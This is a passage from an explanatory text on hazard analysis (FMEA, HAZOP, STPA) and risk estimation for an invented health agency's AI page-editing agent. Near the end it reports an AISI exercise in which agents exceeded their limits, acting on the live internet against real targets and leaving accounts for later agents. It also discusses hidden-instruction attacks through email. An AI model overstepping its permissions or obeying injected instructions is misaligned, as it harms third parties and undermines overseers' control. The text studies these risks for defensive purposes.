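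Asking practitioners can reveal some of the faults missing from a list, but not all of them. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers about their list of 34 fault types, roughly 84% said that it broadly matched their experience. Others named gaps, including failures of coordination between agents. One described outputs that look correct but are logically wrong, which is the failure that matters most for the dose page. The list may miss this failure because it was drawn from bug reports, and developers notice a crash much more easily than a plausible wrong number. The survey has the same weakness, since developers can't recall faults they never detected.

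A team can still look for signs that its list is incomplete. An easy check is to work backwards from each loss to the entries that could lead to it. One of the health agency's losses was a business losing customers over something untrue. Nothing in the FMEA and HAZOP tables above leads to that loss, because both concentrate on doses, so the team should run another study on a page that mentions a recall. It can also check the tables against the kinds of damage, and would find nothing about lost provenance or deception in the FMEA rows.

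Another check is to have two groups search separately, then compare their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use the method to estimate how many bugs remain undiscovered. Suppose the web editors find 30 hazards, the pharmacists find 24, and 18 are on both lists. The pharmacists found 18 of the editors' 30, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all the hazards, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four are missing from both.

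The estimate assumes that the groups search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. If everyone thinks of the wrong dose but misses the old bottles, the lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low, so "four missing" is best read as "at least four". The groups also have to agree on what counts as one hazard, because one group's "wrong dose" could be six rows on the other group's list.

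Once the agent is running, the best evidence that the list is incomplete is an error that matches no row. Each time the web editors correct a page, they can check whether the hazard behind the error is on the list. If it often isn't, the team should repeat the hazard search instead of adding one row at a time. This check covers only errors that somebody spots, so a pharmacist should also compare a random sample of pages with the corresponding notices.

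### Language models as hazard analysts

These methods are slow, and language models can fill in a worksheet in minutes. Several groups have tested how good the results are.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same prompt and the same diagram of a chemical process. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% on a measure of similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of each model's scenarios were semantically valid. The safeguards also included too many procedures for people to follow and too few measures of other kinds.

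As the two scores show, a worksheet can closely resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. Using the cheapest model cost only about one cent per worksheet, but a person still has to find the valid rows. The study used a single diagram and models that are now old, so its exact proportions are weak evidence about current models.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a larger set of cases. The benchmark, published in September 2026, contains 3,000 cases from the car industry, 1,000 of them for testing. In every case the car produces drive force that nobody asked for, while the road, weather, speeds and surrounding traffic vary. The models had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate the risk under the car industry's safety standard.

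The models were poor at the ratings. The best score for the overall risk class was 0.261 on macro-F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A set of simple rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the rate of one serious error, wrongly deciding that a hazard needed no special safety measures, from 14.9% to 41.0%.

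Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better at describing hazards than at rating them, and recommend using models to explore hazards and support documentation. Their scores only partly support this conclusion. The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but the best score for whether the chain of events made sense in the given scenario was 0.200 out of 1. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain this low score. In one example, the experts' answer puts the car on a downhill road, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have lost marks for leaving out something it could not have known.

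SAFARI also can't show whether a model would find a hazard that people had missed, because each case supplies the failure and the basic hazard at the start. This ability matters most when a team is deciding whether to use a model to look for hazards.

Even a fairly good model could make the final list of hazards worse. Siddique argues that reviewers who start from an AI draft spend most of their time checking what is there, see the problem in the draft's terms, and doubt themselves when they think of something it left out, and that managers give them less time because the draft arrived quickly. Siddique calls the combined effect a "competence shadow". In Siddique's example, a person working alone finds 85% of hazards and a model finds 65%. The four effects reduce the reviewer's chance of finding a hazard that the model missed to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 9%. Person and model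 together then find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or about 68%, which is less than the person finds alone. If the person makes a list first and then asks the model for gaps, they find 90%.

Siddique acknowledges that all of these inputs are assumptions. The most important one, the factor of 0.3, looks too pessimistic. It means that a reviewer who spends 30% of the time on independent search finds only 30% as much, but people usually find the obvious hazards early, so the real loss is probably smaller. The order Siddique recommends is still sensible, because it adds almost no work for the team. At the health agency, the editors and pharmacists would finish their own tables before anyone opened a chatbot, then ask it only for what they had missed. They should preferably use a different model from the one that runs the guidance agent, since a model that misreads neighbouring columns may also fail to list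 them as a hazard.

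## Finding hazards by tracing commands and feedback

FMEA is used to find parts that fail, and HAZOP to find steps that depart from their purpose, but some accidents involve neither. The *STPA Handbook* describes a day when drivers in Washington State could not get rental cars off the ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as a parked car does on a moving ferry. Nothing on the cars or the ferries had broken, but the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

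Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for accidents of this kind. They draw the system as a set of loops. In each loop, a *controller* (a person, a program or an organisation) gives commands and gets *feedback* about the results. It bases its commands on a picture of the situation, called a *process model*. If the picture is wrong, even a controller that works properly gives bad commands. A thermostat next to a hot lamp will leave the house cold, even though the thermostat and the heating both work.

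In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted the method to machine learning because assessors who study the training data or the model in isolation overlook hazards that arise between components.

### The four steps

In the first step, the team names the losses, as the invented health agency did with its five, and then the states of the system that could lead to them. The *STPA Handbook* recommends at most seven to ten hazards at this stage. The health agency might start with four:

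- H1: A public page gives advice that the notice in force does not support.
- H2: A public page lacks a warning from the notice in force.
- H3: Nobody can trace a public page to its notice.
- H4: The agency's records show a check that nobody made.

The team restates each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "every public page must agree with the notice in force". The team writes the constraint without specifying a safeguard, so that it doesn't settle on one before looking for better ones.

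In the second step, the team draws the *control structure*, which shows who can command what and what each controller finds out. For the guidance agent, it fits in a small table:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Web editors | Change the agent's instructions; correct a page; restore an older version | Version history; complaints from readers |
| Pharmacist | Correct a page; restore an older version | Questions from the editors |
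| Guidance agent | Rewrite a page; publish it | Notices; existing pages; a message that the page is online |

Any command in the table may be disobeyed. For example, the editors can tell the agent to leave vaccine pages alone, and it may still edit one. The table also shows some weaknesses. Three controllers can change the same page, and none is automatically notified of the others' changes. The pharmacist knows the most about doses but sees only the pages that the editors ask about.

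The third step is to find the *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular situation. There are four ways for this to happen. Applied to the guidance agent's "publish" command, they give:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A notice lowers a dose, and the agent does not publish the new dose | H1 |
| Given when it should not be | The agent publishes a page with a dose that is not in the notice | H1 |
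| Given when it should not be | The agent publishes a page that has lost the link to its notice | H3 |
| Wrongly timed or ordered | The agent publishes a new dose a week before the notice takes effect | H1 |
| Wrongly timed or ordered | The agent handles two notices in reverse order, so the older dose replaces the newer one | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply to a single page | None |

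The last row is empty because only a command that takes time, such as braking, can stop too soon, and publishing one page happens at once. If the agency let a single command publish 40 pages, the command could stop after 25 and leave the website with pages that contradict each other. A page that stays up too long belongs in the first row, because the agent has failed to publish its replacement.

Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete, but that applies only to the kinds of unsafe command, and the team still has to think of the situations. To fill in the fourth row, for example, someone must know that notices have start dates. The situation should be a fact about the world rather than a mistaken belief. "The agent publishes the daily total because it mistakes that total for the single dose" combines an unsafe command with one of its causes, and the team may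 then forget to look for other causes.

In the fourth step, the team looks for those causes by writing *loss scenarios*. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) sorts these into four types. The controller may behave incorrectly, for example if the agent reads the wrong column. The controller may get wrong feedback or none, such as when the search returns a superseded notice. The command may never arrive, perhaps because the website times out. Or the system that receives the command may behave incorrectly, for example by updating the text of a page but not its dose table.

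Several of these factors also appeared in the FMEA worksheet, and just listing them again would add little. Leveson and Thomas therefore want each scenario written as a story that shows how the factors combine.

### A false page with no faulty part

In an invented scenario, the regulator lowers the dose of a children's fever medicine from 5 millilitres to 4. The guidance agent reads the notice correctly, publishes the new dose and marks the notice as done. The new wording is longer and pushes the dose table off the side of the screen on phones, but nobody had asked the agent to check the layout. Twenty minutes later, a web editor notices the problem and restores the previous version, as the agency's procedure for layout problems requires. This fixes the table but also changes the published dose back to 5 millilitres.

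Nothing in the system will correct this. The agent acts only on new notices, and its records list this one as done. The publishing system published exactly what it received. The version history shows an authorised change by a member of staff, and the editors don't contact the pharmacist because they have no question to ask. The old dose stays online until the regulator issues another notice about the medicine or a reader complains.

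In STPA's terms, the unsafe command is a missing one. The page shows an older dose, and the agent does not publish the current one because it receives no feedback that somebody restored the page. FMEA would probably miss this, since no part fails, and HAZOP would find it only if the team had listed the editor's repair as a step. To prevent it, the agency could put the notice back in the agent's queue whenever somebody restores a page, or show editors any dose that a restoration will change.

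*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) analyses an incident at Google in which correct source data led to false information. It uses an accident investigation method based on the same theory as STPA. Google Maps imported official US Census data and began to show "(balance)" after the names of some cities. The Census correctly uses "Indianapolis city (balance)" to mean the merged city and county minus the towns inside it that kept their own governments, but the label was wrong on a map.

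The data passed Google's evaluation. The evaluation tool had no check for wrong city names, and the specialists had no set method for choosing which states to sample. In an earlier version of the talk, Barroso (2025) showed that the names were right in 44 states and wrong in six, so a sample could easily miss the problem. The import team believed its existing policy would catch any error, because the quality of earlier datasets had been the same everywhere. After users reported the names, staff corrected some by hand and also rolled back the whole dataset, and the two repairs conflicted. An ordinary investigation had blamed the tool and the sampling, and Barroso also explained why competent people had trusted them.

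Missing feedback can also defeat a safeguard. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a Google program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota to match. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it sent no alert that a change was pending. The cut took effect, and a significant outage followed. The health agency would make the same mistake if it delayed every new dose by a day without alerting the pharmacist.

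### From hazards to enforceable rules

STPA produces requirements in ordinary language, which a language model might not follow. Doshi and colleagues propose turning them into rules that other software can enforce. In their example, the calendar agent moves a work meeting and emails colleagues about it, revealing the medical appointment that caused the change. This happens even though the user has approved the move, there is no attacker, and each tool works correctly.

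Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from the losses. Emails about an event may contain only its essential details, and nothing private unless the user explicitly authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify the other attendees.

A program can't easily check what is "essential" or "prompt", so they make both requirements more precise. The first becomes a rule on data flow. The details of an event are private to anyone who is not attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that are private to its recipient. The second becomes a rule on the order of tools, under which an email to every attendee must directly follow each change. They then sort the agent's possible actions into four tiers:

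- *Block:* private data may not flow into an email.
- *Require:* after changing an event, the agent must email each attendee once.
- *Allow:* the first such email to each attendee needs no confirmation that it is necessary.
- *Confirm:* the user must approve any email that would include private information.

A separate program would intercept every tool call and apply the rules to it, so the rules would hold whatever the language model wrote. The program needs information about which data are private, so Doshi and colleagues would extend the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Every tool would have to label what it can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. Such labels are now few and optional. A tool could also mark data as "unsure", and the program would then prompt the user to decide.

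A cautious developer could block all emails once the agent has listed the user's events, since it has then seen private details. But the agent has to look at the calendar to find a conflict, so this rule might prevent it from ever telling anyone about a change. A more flexible rule would hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

Doshi and colleagues checked the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a set limit, for one that breaks a rule. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data leaked into an outside email. With the rules in place, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

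That result applies to a formal model of a narrow agent. The search would not reveal a leak that takes more steps than the limit allows, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's calls. The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. If the calendar tool labelled the clinic appointment as public, the rules would let it through. Doshi and colleagues expect an organisation to be able to trust the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need something more, such as certification.

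### Why such rules protect truth less well

Secrecy depends on where information goes, and a program can track data marked "private" from a calendar to an email without understanding it. Similar rules can protect provenance, which depends on where information came from. The health agency could block publication of any text that draws on an unverified source, and require the agent to save a link to the notice before it publishes.

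But these rules do not check whether a page is true. If the guidance agent opens a verified notice and copies the daily total instead of the single dose, the wrong number still comes from a trusted source, carries correct labels, and passes through permitted tools in the required order. The calendar rules have the same gap, because they ensure that every attendee gets an email but not that the email gives the right time. A high trust label would not have helped in the Google Maps case either, since an official census is about as trustworthy as a source can be.

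Rules can still prevent some false content. If the regulator published its doses as structured data, ordinary code could copy each number into the page, and a rule could stop the language model from writing in that cell. The model could then no longer miscopy a dose, but it could still select the wrong notice, such as the one for adult tablets. The code would also copy any misprint by the regulator.

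### Comparisons with FMEA and HAZOP

According to the *STPA Handbook*, in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP and FMEA's close relative FMECA, STPA found all the scenarios they found and many more, in much less time and for much less money. The Handbook supports this claim with a general reference to workshop presentations and gives no figures. Leveson, who co-wrote the Handbook, also developed the theory behind STPA.

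*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more careful test, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. About 20 experts from aviation authorities and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by the standard methods. The organisers then compared both sets of results with problems that had come up in operation, which neither group had known about. The experts using STPA found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed.

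This is better evidence than the Handbook's claim, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method. A second team taking a fresh look at a system might find new flaws with any method. The conclusions rest on surveys and evaluations by the participants, the exercises were small, and Thomas co-authored the Handbook. Thomas and Van Houdt add that a team needs an expert facilitator, typically someone with years of experience leading large STPA projects, but a health agency is unlikely to employ one.

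*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot study at Google, published by Falzone and Thomas in 2021, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. Falzone and Treynor Sloss later put the effort at Google at "engineer-weeks" per analysis and reported hundreds of scenarios across several systems. These results suggest that STPA can be worth the effort in complicated software, though the count of preventable incidents is a judgement made in hindsight, and neither account compares STPA with FMEA or HAZOP on the same task. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* mentions that the company is adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software.

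For the guidance agent, STPA gives 28 combinations to consider, because the three controllers have seven commands between them and each command can be unsafe in four ways. The HAZOP study had 135. STPA is not necessarily quicker, though, because one combination can cover several situations, and each situation needs its own scenarios. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes a language model fill in every combination or explain why it does not apply. The tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

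A language model can write such lists cheaply. Hong and colleagues generated the hazards for their hiking chatbot in a few minutes for under $2. After merging, 50 hazards remained, and they explored safeguards for only three. Tetteh and colleagues warn that a model may cite safety standards that do not exist or write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

The methods also find different problems. Applying HAZOP's guide words revealed a quotation that stopped before the daily limit and advice that had lost its "not". In STPA, both would fall under "publishes a page that the notice does not support", and a hurried team might not look for the specific errors. But STPA is the only one of the three that leads naturally to the editor who restores an old dose. A small agency could use STPA for the whole system, HAZOP for the step in which the agent rewrites a page,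 and FMEA for the connections between components.

### Ranking without likelihoods

In STPA, the analyst asks whether a command could lead to a hazard under the worst conditions, without estimating how likely that is. The analyst keeps the command on the list even if a safeguard already exists. This is useful because it stops a team from dismissing a scenario by assuming the pharmacist would notice. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they could lead to.

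This ranking does little to separate the guidance agent's scenarios, because nearly every unsafe way to publish a dose could harm a child. A scenario that happens every week ranks the same as one that might happen once in a decade. The number of scenarios doesn't show how likely a hazard is either, since a hazard with twenty possible causes can be rarer than a hazard with one.

The agency can act on some findings without a finer ranking. For example, showing editors which doses a restoration will change takes so little effort that it is worth doing however rare the problem is. But to choose which edits the pharmacist should check, the agency needs to know how often the agent gets each kind of edit wrong.

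## Estimating how likely each hazard is

An assessor can estimate likelihood by testing the agent, counting past incidents, asking experts, or working through the steps of a scenario. Test results apply to real work only if the test cases resemble it, and a count of incidents is accurate only if people noticed and reported them. Experts need experience with similar systems. The estimate for a scenario is no more reliable than the figures for its steps.

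The team also has to choose a unit, such as errors per edit or errors per year. The hypothetical guidance agent makes 10,400 edits a year, so one error in a thousand edits comes to about ten errors a year. Finally, the team has to decide which errors count. For the guidance agent, a *material error* is an edit that creates one of the agency's listed hazards, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning, and clumsy phrasing doesn't count.

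### What a clean test can show

Suppose the health agency has the agent make 300 test edits, and a pharmacist compares each one with its notice and finds no material error. (All figures about the agency are invented.) A fairly unreliable agent could also pass this test, so the result doesn't show that the agent almost never makes a material error.

If the chance of a material error is *p* per edit, the chance of 300 correct edits in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% when *p* is 1%, and lower when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 1% the *95% upper bound* on *p* after 300 edits without an error. In general, *n* tests without an error give an upper bound of about 3/*n*.

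One percent of 10,400 is 104, so the clean test is compatible with anywhere from zero to 104 material errors a year. An agent that makes ten such errors a year would pass the same test about three times in four, so the agency can't use the test to tell it apart from a perfect one.

To support a claim of fewer than one error a year, the agency would need about 3 × 10,400 = 31,200 tests without an error, which is three years of the agent's normal work. If each check takes ten minutes, a pharmacist would need 5,200 hours to do them all. The vendor would probably replace the model before the pharmacist finished.

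A single error in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or more than 160 errors a year. After fixing the cause, the team would need to test the agent on new notices. A clean result on the same 300 tests would no longer justify the 1% bound, because the team would have adjusted the agent to those particular notices.

The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist catches every error. If the pharmacist catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to 1.25%, or 130 errors a year. It assumes that the tests are independent, too. Suppose the 300 edits come from only 60 notices, with five edits each, and that the agent's errors come from confusing layouts. Then the agency has in effect tested only 60 layouts, and the bound is about 5%, or 520 errors a year.

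An overall rate can also hide the error rate for the edits that matter most. If 30 of the 300 tests changed a dose, the upper bound on the error rate for dose changes alone is about 10%. If a tenth of the agent's real edits, or 1,040 a year, change a dose, up to about 100 of them could be wrong. The agency would learn more by using all 300 tests on dose changes. If none failed, the bound would be about ten wrong doses a year, though the tests would not measure errors in telephone numbers.

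### A large test of document editing

Few agencies can afford thousands of tests, so it is worth looking for larger studies by others. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on work fairly similar to the guidance agent's. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, released in April 2026, contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, film subtitles and sheet music, with 5 to 10 editing tasks for each set.

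Scoring models on document editing normally requires experts to write a correct version of every edited document. Laban and colleagues avoided this by making every task reversible. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original. Ten such round trips make 20 interactions, and a program scores how much of the original is intact. The program compares content rather than letters, so changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" doesn't lower the score, while changing it to "800 g" lowers it a lot.

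All 19 models damaged the documents, losing half of the content on average. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25%. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for a field if it kept at least 98% of the content after 20 interactions. Most models met this standard only for Python code. The best model met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

The table shows six of the models. A *critical failure* is a single round trip in which the score drops by at least ten points.

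| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

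GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions, but Kimi was nearly 16 points ahead by the end, so a short test could have misled a buyer.

### Why the average loss per step misleads

A loss of 25% over 20 interactions is about 1.4% per interaction, because 0.986 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.75. The guidance agent changes the average page five times a year, so an assessor might conclude that each page will lose about 7% of its content in a year.

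But the three strongest models' losses slowed from about 2.5% per interaction in the first round trip to 0.4% in the last. These models had lost about 9% after four interactions and 12% after six, so 7% is too low an estimate for a page that has just had its first five edits.

In most round trips the strong models reproduced the document almost perfectly, but in a few they lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. These critical failures account for about 80% of all the damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 20 interactions without a critical failure in 62% of its runs.

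An average of 1.4% damage per edit could mean that every edit slightly damages a page, or that one edit in 14 ruins a fifth of a page and the rest are perfect. A pharmacist who checked ten edits would see the problem immediately if every edit did some damage. But if only one in 14 did, all ten would look fine almost half the time, even though the agent was damaging about 14 pages a week.

The frequency of critical failures is therefore more useful for a hazard assessment than the average loss. In the first round trip, critical failures occurred in 6.5% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 14% of runs with Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4. If the risk is split evenly between the round trip's two interactions, it is about 3% to 7% per edit. At 200 edits a week, the guidance agent would badly damage roughly 7 to 14 pages a week.

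Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly corrupted it, leaving the passage in place but with errors. Software that flags pages when they suddenly become shorter would therefore miss some of this damage.

### Applying the result to another agent

There are good reasons to expect the guidance agent to do better than this. Most of its edits are local, and local changes were much easier for the models than tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up on the same research, describes the benchmark as a stress test rather than a measure of how products perform, and points out that many products include checking steps and specialised tools that the benchmark left out.

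The models are also old. The score rose from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, which dates from March 2026. A current model would probably lose less than 25%, but we can't estimate how much less from this trend. The benchmark is public, so the agency could ask its vendor to run the current model on it.

Other results suggest that the guidance agent could do worse. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of six points. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5% without these tools and 68.3% with them. The models damaged longer documents more, and the difference grew with the number of interactions. Each extra 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. When Laban and colleagues removed irrelevant documents, GPT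 5.4's final score rose to 77.8%. An agent that searches 2,000 similar pages will often have irrelevant text in its context.

The scoring method can also give bad edits too high a score, because the result is easier to reverse when a model does only part of a task. A language model used to check whether the others had followed their instructions classified about one step in six as only partly carried out.

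On balance, the agency shouldn't enter 3% or 7% in its worksheet. It can use the study to design its own test that includes long pages, irrelevant search results and several consecutive edits to the same page.

The agency should also vary the length of the agent's runs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how agents' success declines as tasks get longer, using 10,664 recorded runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically, as it would with a constant chance of error at each step. At a constant 1% chance of error, an agent would complete 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. The other eight combinations had a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. If the guidance agent has a cliff like this, 300 notices that each affect one page would not reveal it, but a notice that renames a medicine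 on 60 pages might.

### How much depends on the model and the measure

A likelihood estimate for one model may be useless for another. In DELEGATE-52, 77.2% of GPT 4o's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, about twelve times the share for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the vendor changes the model that the agent runs on, the agency can't assume that its old estimate is even roughly right.

Assessors should also check what a percentage is a share of. Suppose a vendor reports how often its model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. A hypothetical model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest gives a wrong answer to 6% of all questions. A model that answers only 50% correctly and guesses on 12% of the rest also gives a wrong answer to 6% of all questions, even though its guessing rate is one-fifth as high.

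Even for a single model, the error rate can differ several-fold depending on how it is measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 6.5% chance of a critical failure in the first round trip and a 38.1% chance over all ten.

For the guidance agent, the stricter measure is closer to what the agency needs, because the same page goes through many edits and parents need it to be right every time. The agent will also receive the same kinds of notice repeatedly, in slightly different wording. The agency could give the agent each test notice several times, with small changes, and count the notices it gets wrong at least once.

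The result also depends on who or what checks the test edits. If the agency used a language model instead of a pharmacist, it could record a clean test for an agent that had made errors. When Laban and colleagues tried GPT 5.4 as a judge, its scores explained less than a quarter of the variation in their own program's scores on the harder cases. Language models tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

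### Counting incidents

Incident records come from real use, so the cases are realistic. But they leave out errors that nobody noticed, and they rarely include how many runs went well. Without that number, ten incidents could mean a rate of one in twenty runs or one in a million.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gives an unusually complete count of incidents in its *Incident Report*. It reports running a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting harm.

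Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4% (Wilson method). But the average combines models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 it took part in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, or about 3% of its 35. The remaining 44 runs had no such action. An agency that used 8% as its estimate would greatly underestimate the rate for Mythos 5 and overestimate it for most of the other models.

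The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Several of the ten runs may therefore share a cause, in which case the true range is wider than the calculated one.

The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so we can't use the count to estimate a rate for an agent that edits health pages.

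The count does make a likelihood of zero hard to defend for an agent with similar freedom. The agency's 300 edits were all tasks that the agent could complete. The count suggests that the agency should also test tasks that cannot be completed properly, such as a notice that refers to a missing table, to see whether the agent stops or finds a way around the problem.

### Experts and scenarios

When there are no good counts, assessors ask people who know the work. If they simply ask a pharmacist for a number, the answer may depend on the pharmacist's mood or on the last error they saw. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a structured procedure that includes calibration and states uncertainty explicitly. In practice, each expert might privately give a range and the reasons for it. The organisers also ask for ranges on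 things they can check, such as how many pages the human editors corrected last year. They then give less weight to experts whose ranges usually miss the true answer.

Estimating likelihood from experience works less well for an agent than for a familiar machine. A pharmacist may know well how often people misread a notice, but a language model makes different errors. It might never mistype a digit but still make up an age limit that isn't in the notice.

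The experts can estimate a hazard's likelihood more easily if the team breaks the hazard into steps. In one scenario, the agent copies the daily total from a notice with neighbouring columns. The agency expects 1,040 dose changes a year. Suppose its experts think that 5% of the notices have this layout and that the agent misreads 2% of those. The estimate is then 1,040 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about one wrong dose a year.

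The experts may be quite unsure of their numbers, even though the result looks precise. If the layout could occur in 2% to 10% of notices, and the agent could misread 0.2% to 10% of those, the result could be anywhere from one wrong dose every 24 years to ten a year. The team should record the whole range.

The breakdown is still useful because it shows which number to measure. The team could write 300 notices with neighbouring columns and run the agent on them. If it made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate for this layout would be 1%. Even if 10% of notices had the layout, the agent would make at most about one such error a year. Establishing the same limit with ordinary tests would have taken 31,200 of them, though this limit covers only one scenario.

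Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give a wrong estimate when the steps are connected. Touzet and colleagues observe that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such connections. For example, if the notices with neighbouring columns are also the ones that arrive as poor scans, which the agent misreads more often than usual, an estimate based on its average rate of misreading would be too low.

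### Hazards that somebody causes on purpose

None of these methods works well for attacks. A confusing layout causes accidental errors at a roughly steady rate, but an attacker chooses when to act, looks for the weakest point, and tries something else after a failure. If the agency learns to filter hidden text out of emails, the attacker might put the same text in a document that a manufacturer links to.

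A long record without attacks is therefore weak evidence that there won't be any. Perhaps nobody had a reason to attack, or nobody had noticed how to. When the web editors connect the agent to an email inbox, the old record no longer applies. If somebody finds a message that works, they can send it again for every medicine on the website.

A low success rate offers little protection when an attacker can try many times. If a hidden instruction fools the agent 1% of the time, someone who can send 300 messages has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is the same calculation as for the 300 clean tests. An attacker can exploit an error rate that was too low to show up reliably in testing.

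Insurers can set prices for burglary cover because they insure thousands of houses against thousands of burglars, whose individual choices average out. The agency could similarly estimate how much crude, automated spam its inbox will get, but this method doesn't work for a single person who wants a false recall notice on its website, because there are no other people's choices to average.

The agency can still test how often known attacks succeed, and estimate how much money, skill and access an attacker would need. It is safer to assume that somebody will attempt an attack. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, suggest borrowing from game theory, for example by choosing the defence whose worst outcome is least bad, which doesn't require estimating how likely each attack is. They also recommend giving attackers fewer ways in, which for the agency could mean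 accepting notices only from the regulator's own website.

They would apply the same strategies to the language model itself as models become more capable. The agents in the AISI exercise searched for ways around obstacles much as an attacker would, although nobody had told them to attack anyone. A rate measured on easy tasks may not hold when an agent has a reason to look for workarounds.

### With or without probabilities

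Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace combine their scenarios into a *probabilistic risk assessment*. In the simplest form, they list every harmful event, multiply each one's yearly frequency by the harm it does, and add up the results. Gutfraind and Bier write this as *R* = Σ *fᵢcᵢ*, where *fᵢ* is the frequency of event *i* and *cᵢ* is its consequence.

They then argue that it is impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the events or reliably estimate how often they happen, and because attackers adapt. They propose choosing from more than 100 strategies that reduce risk even when the probabilities are unknown. These come from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. Some are familiar, such as putting several different filters in a row, or designing a system to stop and call a person when something unusual happens.

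The evidence for this catalogue is thin. Gutfraind and Bier cite an earlier study, co-written by Gutfraind, that applied it to a system with a hallucination problem. In that study, 15% of the strategies were judged to be highly promising and new to the project, and another 31% were already in use or had come up before. This suggests the catalogue is a good source of ideas, but it doesn't show that the ideas prevented any hallucinations.

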